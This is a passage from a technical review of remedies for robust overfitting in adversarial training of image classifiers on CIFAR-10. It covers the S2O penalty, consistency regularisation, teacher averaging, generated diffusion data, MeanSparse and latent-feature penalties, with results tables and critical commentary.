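$R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, $B$ is an upper bound on input length, $\epsilon$ is the $\ell_2$ attack budget and $m$ is the number of training examples. $\Phi$ combines how far each layer can stretch its input with terms that grow as the noise becomes more correlated. For two weights whose noise has correlation $r$, $\det R$ is $1-r^2$, so the term $-\ln\det R$ is 0 when the noise is uncorrelated and 1.66 when $r$ is 0.9.

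The theorem doesn't imply that a network with less correlated weights generalises better, although Jin and colleagues conclude that training should reduce correlation. The correlation in the theorem is that of noise introduced for the proof, and the theorem holds for whatever correlation one chooses. Uncorrelated noise minimises both terms that involve correlation, so it always gives a smaller bound than correlated noise for the same network.

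The bound is also too loose to make predictions. If each of 18 layers can double the length of its input, $\Phi$ contains the factor $4^{18}$, or about 69 billion, while $m$ is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The bound is then far above 1, the largest possible error rate.

To compute the S2O penalty, Jin and colleagues use a series of approximations to replace the weight correlations with a matrix computed from the features that enter a layer. They average the product of each pair of features over the images, invert the resulting matrix and rescale it so that its diagonal entries are 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries. For two features of equal size with a correlation of 0.6, the off-diagonal entries are −0.6 and the penalty is 2.72, compared with 2 for uncorrelated features. To save time, they apply the penalty only to the last layer, on both clean and attacked images, so in practice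 S2O regularises latent features.

Tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show that two reductions in the gap between training and test accuracy can have different causes. Both accuracies were measured under 20-step PGD.

| Penalty strength | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | Test accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
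| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

With a penalty strength of 0.1, the gap between training and test accuracy narrows by 3.17 points, of which 2.34 come from higher test accuracy. At 0.4, it narrows by 4.07 points, but 3.92 of them come from lower training accuracy. The network trained at 0.4 has the smallest gap in the table but is slightly less robust under AutoAttack than the network trained without the penalty, so choosing the strength by the gap alone would give the wrong setting.

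S2O increases the training time per epoch by about 19%. Its benefit is less certain when combined with stronger methods. Adding it to TRADES with AWP on a Wide ResNet raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 59.67% to 61.12% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 55.9%. On a ResNet-18, adding it to the same methods raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points.

### Augmentation and agreement between attacked views

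Data augmentation changes training images at random so that the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally uses only small shifts and horizontal flips. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) added AutoAugment, a more varied set of changes that includes altered colours and masked patches. It also penalised differences between the network's predictions for two versions of the same image.

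At each update, they create two random versions of an image, attack each one separately and train on both. The penalty compares the two predictions $p$ and $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q),$$

which is 0 when they agree. Before comparing the predictions, they divide the class scores by 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities. Suppose the network gives "cat" 80% on one attacked version and 60% on the other, with the rest on "dog". Sharpening changes these to 94% and 69%, and the penalty rises from 0.024 to 0.056.

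The penalty relies on attacks carrying information about the image. When an attack succeeded, the network's wrong prediction was the class it had ranked second for the clean image 77% of the time. Requiring the predictions for two attacked versions of an image to match therefore teaches the network which classes the image resembles, much as soft labels do. Applying the penalty to the clean versions instead lowered accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%.

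Most of the improvement came from augmentation. For a PreActResNet-18 at the end of training, accuracy under the same attack was 44.86% with the usual shifts and flips, 55.18% with AutoAugment and 56.38% with the penalty as well. The following AutoAttack results (%) on CIFAR-10 combine both changes:

| Network and base method | Best, without | Best, with | Last, without | Last, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
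| PreActResNet-18, plain | 47.63 | 49.05 | 40.43 | 48.57 |
| PreActResNet-18, TRADES | 49.32 | 49.01 | 46.32 | 47.68 |
| WRN-34-10, plain | 51.24 | 54.08 | 45.62 | 52.36 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.02 | 53.11 | 46.17 | 51.94 |

The last checkpoints improve in every row, by up to 8 points. With TRADES, however, the best checkpoints hardly change, so the method mainly provides the same benefit as early stopping.

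These results partly conflict with earlier reports that augmentation doesn't help. Rice and colleagues tested Cutout and mixup, which vary images less than AutoAugment does. Other groups had tried AutoAugment with TRADES, and Tack and colleagues also found no benefit from that combination. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.03% with AutoAugment and 46.32% without it. They suggest that strong augmentation lowers a TRADES network's confidence too much. Switching to AutoAugment only after epoch 100 raised accuracy to 48.50%.

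The choice of penalty also affects robustness. Without a penalty, TRADES reached 50.83% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 46.32% under AutoAttack. The Jensen–Shannon penalty raised these to 55.00% and 47.68%. A penalty based on the one-sided Kullback–Leibler divergence raised accuracy under PGD to 53.58% but lowered it under AutoAttack to 43.25%.

Attacking two versions of each image doubles the computation per epoch. Tack and colleagues found that they could halve the number of epochs and lose only 0.07 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, so total computation need not rise. Compared with AWP on a PreActResNet-18, their method was less accurate under AutoAttack (48.57% against 49.60%) but much more accurate on clean images (86.45% against 80.34%). With only a tenth of the training set, it reached 41.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 34.7% for AWP.

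Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, take their target from a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights. With their decay rate of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates, or two and a half epochs. A penalty pulls the first network's predictions on attacked images towards the teacher's predictions on clean ones.

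They measured the gap at the last checkpoint with ten-step PGD, and AutoAttack accuracy as the highest at any checkpoint. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18:

| Method | Gap, last checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, best |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 42.05 | 46.96% |
| With two attacked views | 17.64 | 49.16% |
| With averaged teacher | 17.41 | 50.75% |
| TRADES | 26.17 | 49.57% |
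| With two attacked views | 12.25 | 49.34% |
| With averaged teacher | 15.50 | 51.16% |

Adding two attacked views to TRADES more than halved the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and on attacked test images, but it did not improve the best accuracy. With plain adversarial training, the gap narrowed by 24 points. A rise in robust test accuracy can explain only about 11 of those points, because that accuracy never exceeded 55.64% with the penalty and typically ends near 45% without it. The other 13 or so must come from lower accuracy on attacked training images.

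Starting the teacher penalty in the first epoch instead of at epoch 100 led to the same trade-off, with a smaller gap (13.23 points instead of 17.41) but lower AutoAttack accuracy (49.63% instead of 50.75%). Averaging the weights had almost no effect on the gap. It raised test accuracy soon after the first cut in the learning rate, but the network without averaging later caught up.

### Extra and generated images

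Adding training images addresses the shortage of information that the sample-complexity theory describes. These can be unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labels and adversarial training then treats as correctly labelled. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 such images to CIFAR-10, which lowered the best robust test error from 46.7% to 40.2%. This was the only remedy they tested that clearly improved on early stopping. Early stopping was still necessary, because the error swung widely between epochs late in training and averaged 47.1%.

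The benefits of extra data and AWP overlap. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, adding AWP to TRADES raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.1 points, but by only 0.5 points (from 59.53% to 60.05%) when the network already used extra unlabelled images.

Diffusion models can supply more training images without new photographs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. If it trains only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, its output can't contain information from any others. But it does add a good approximation of what lies between the known images, which an adversarially trained classifier fails to learn on its own.

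*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that adding 20 million generated images to the training data moved the best checkpoint from epoch 86 of 400 to the end of the run. Early stopping therefore no longer brought a significant gain, and short runs ended before the network had learned enough.

A likely reason is that the network trains on most images only a few times, so it has little chance to memorise them. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, showing 20 million images once takes 400 epochs. Robust accuracy on the training images should therefore stay lower while test accuracy rises, which would narrow the gap between them.

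*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in its review of earlier work, describes scaling laws in which better generated images make training more efficient, while poor ones limit the benefit of a larger dataset. Using generated images also requires training the generator, producing the images and running adversarial training for much longer, so it takes by far the most computation of the remedies here.

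### The current leaders

The top networks on RobustBench are large models trained with generated data. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models to test evaluation software. Their robust accuracy ranges from 43.21%, for a fast single-step form of adversarial training, to 70.69%, for the best network from the 2023 work on diffusion data. The overall leader improves on this in two steps, reaching 75.28%.

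The first step was the 2024 study of scaling laws and human judgement, which trained a Wide ResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the basic width. This network has about 366 million parameters, ten times as many as a WRN-28-10, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The study also beat the previous record with a smaller network that needed 20% less computation to train, because it balanced model size and data better than earlier recipes, which had done so poorly. Its scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

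The second step, introduced in *MeanSparse*, a 2024 paper by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, changed the network's latent features without retraining it. This step replaces any feature value close to that feature's average with the average. Small variations around the average then have no effect on later layers, so an attacker can't exploit them. This raised the accuracy of the 94-layer network to 75.28%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the same change raised the accuracy of the leading network of the time from 59.56% to 62.12%.

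MeanSparse acts after training, so it isn't a regulariser, and it doesn't make feature shifts more consistent within a class. But it shows that changing latent features can still help a network trained on large amounts of generated data. Part of the gain could come from weaker attacks, though, because a feature stuck at its average passes no gradient back to the attacker.

### Adding a latent-feature penalty to generated data

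Two experiments from 2026 test latent regularisers on top of generated data. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. Their total loss is

$$L_{AT} - \lambda\,\cos\!\big(g(f(x^{adv})),\, h(x_t)\big),$$

where $L_{AT}$ is the TRADES loss, $f(x^{adv})$ is the classifier's features for an attacked image, and $h(x_t)$ is the frozen diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the clean image. The small network $g$ translates between the two kinds of features, and training discards it at the end. The classifier therefore costs nothing extra to run, but every training image needs diffusion features.

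Diffusion features were chosen as the target because they are varied and already somewhat robust. A linear classifier using them resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network did, but was much less robust than an adversarially trained network against larger ones. Adversarial training kept each image's clean and attacked features close together but made the features of different images less varied.

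Huang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with 1, 20 and 50 million generated images, using two Wide ResNets and a vision transformer, and on ImageNet with 4 million. They report consistent improvements in clean and robust accuracy. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 67.31% to 67.86%.

The gain of 0.55 points is small, but it shows that guiding latent features still has some benefit when training uses generated data. Why guidance helps is less clear. The penalty pulls attacked features towards a target computed from the clean image, which should make them more stable, but it also gives the classifier a second training signal from a powerful model. Using another model's features as the target would help separate the two effects.

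Jin and colleagues took a network trained with a million generated images and fine-tuned it for five epochs with the S2O penalty. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.0% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points in a similar experiment on Tiny-ImageNet. They report no network fine-tuned for the same five epochs without the penalty, so the extra training could account for gains this small.

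Neither penalty targets the dispersion of feature shifts. There appears to be no published test of shift consistency regularisation with generated data.
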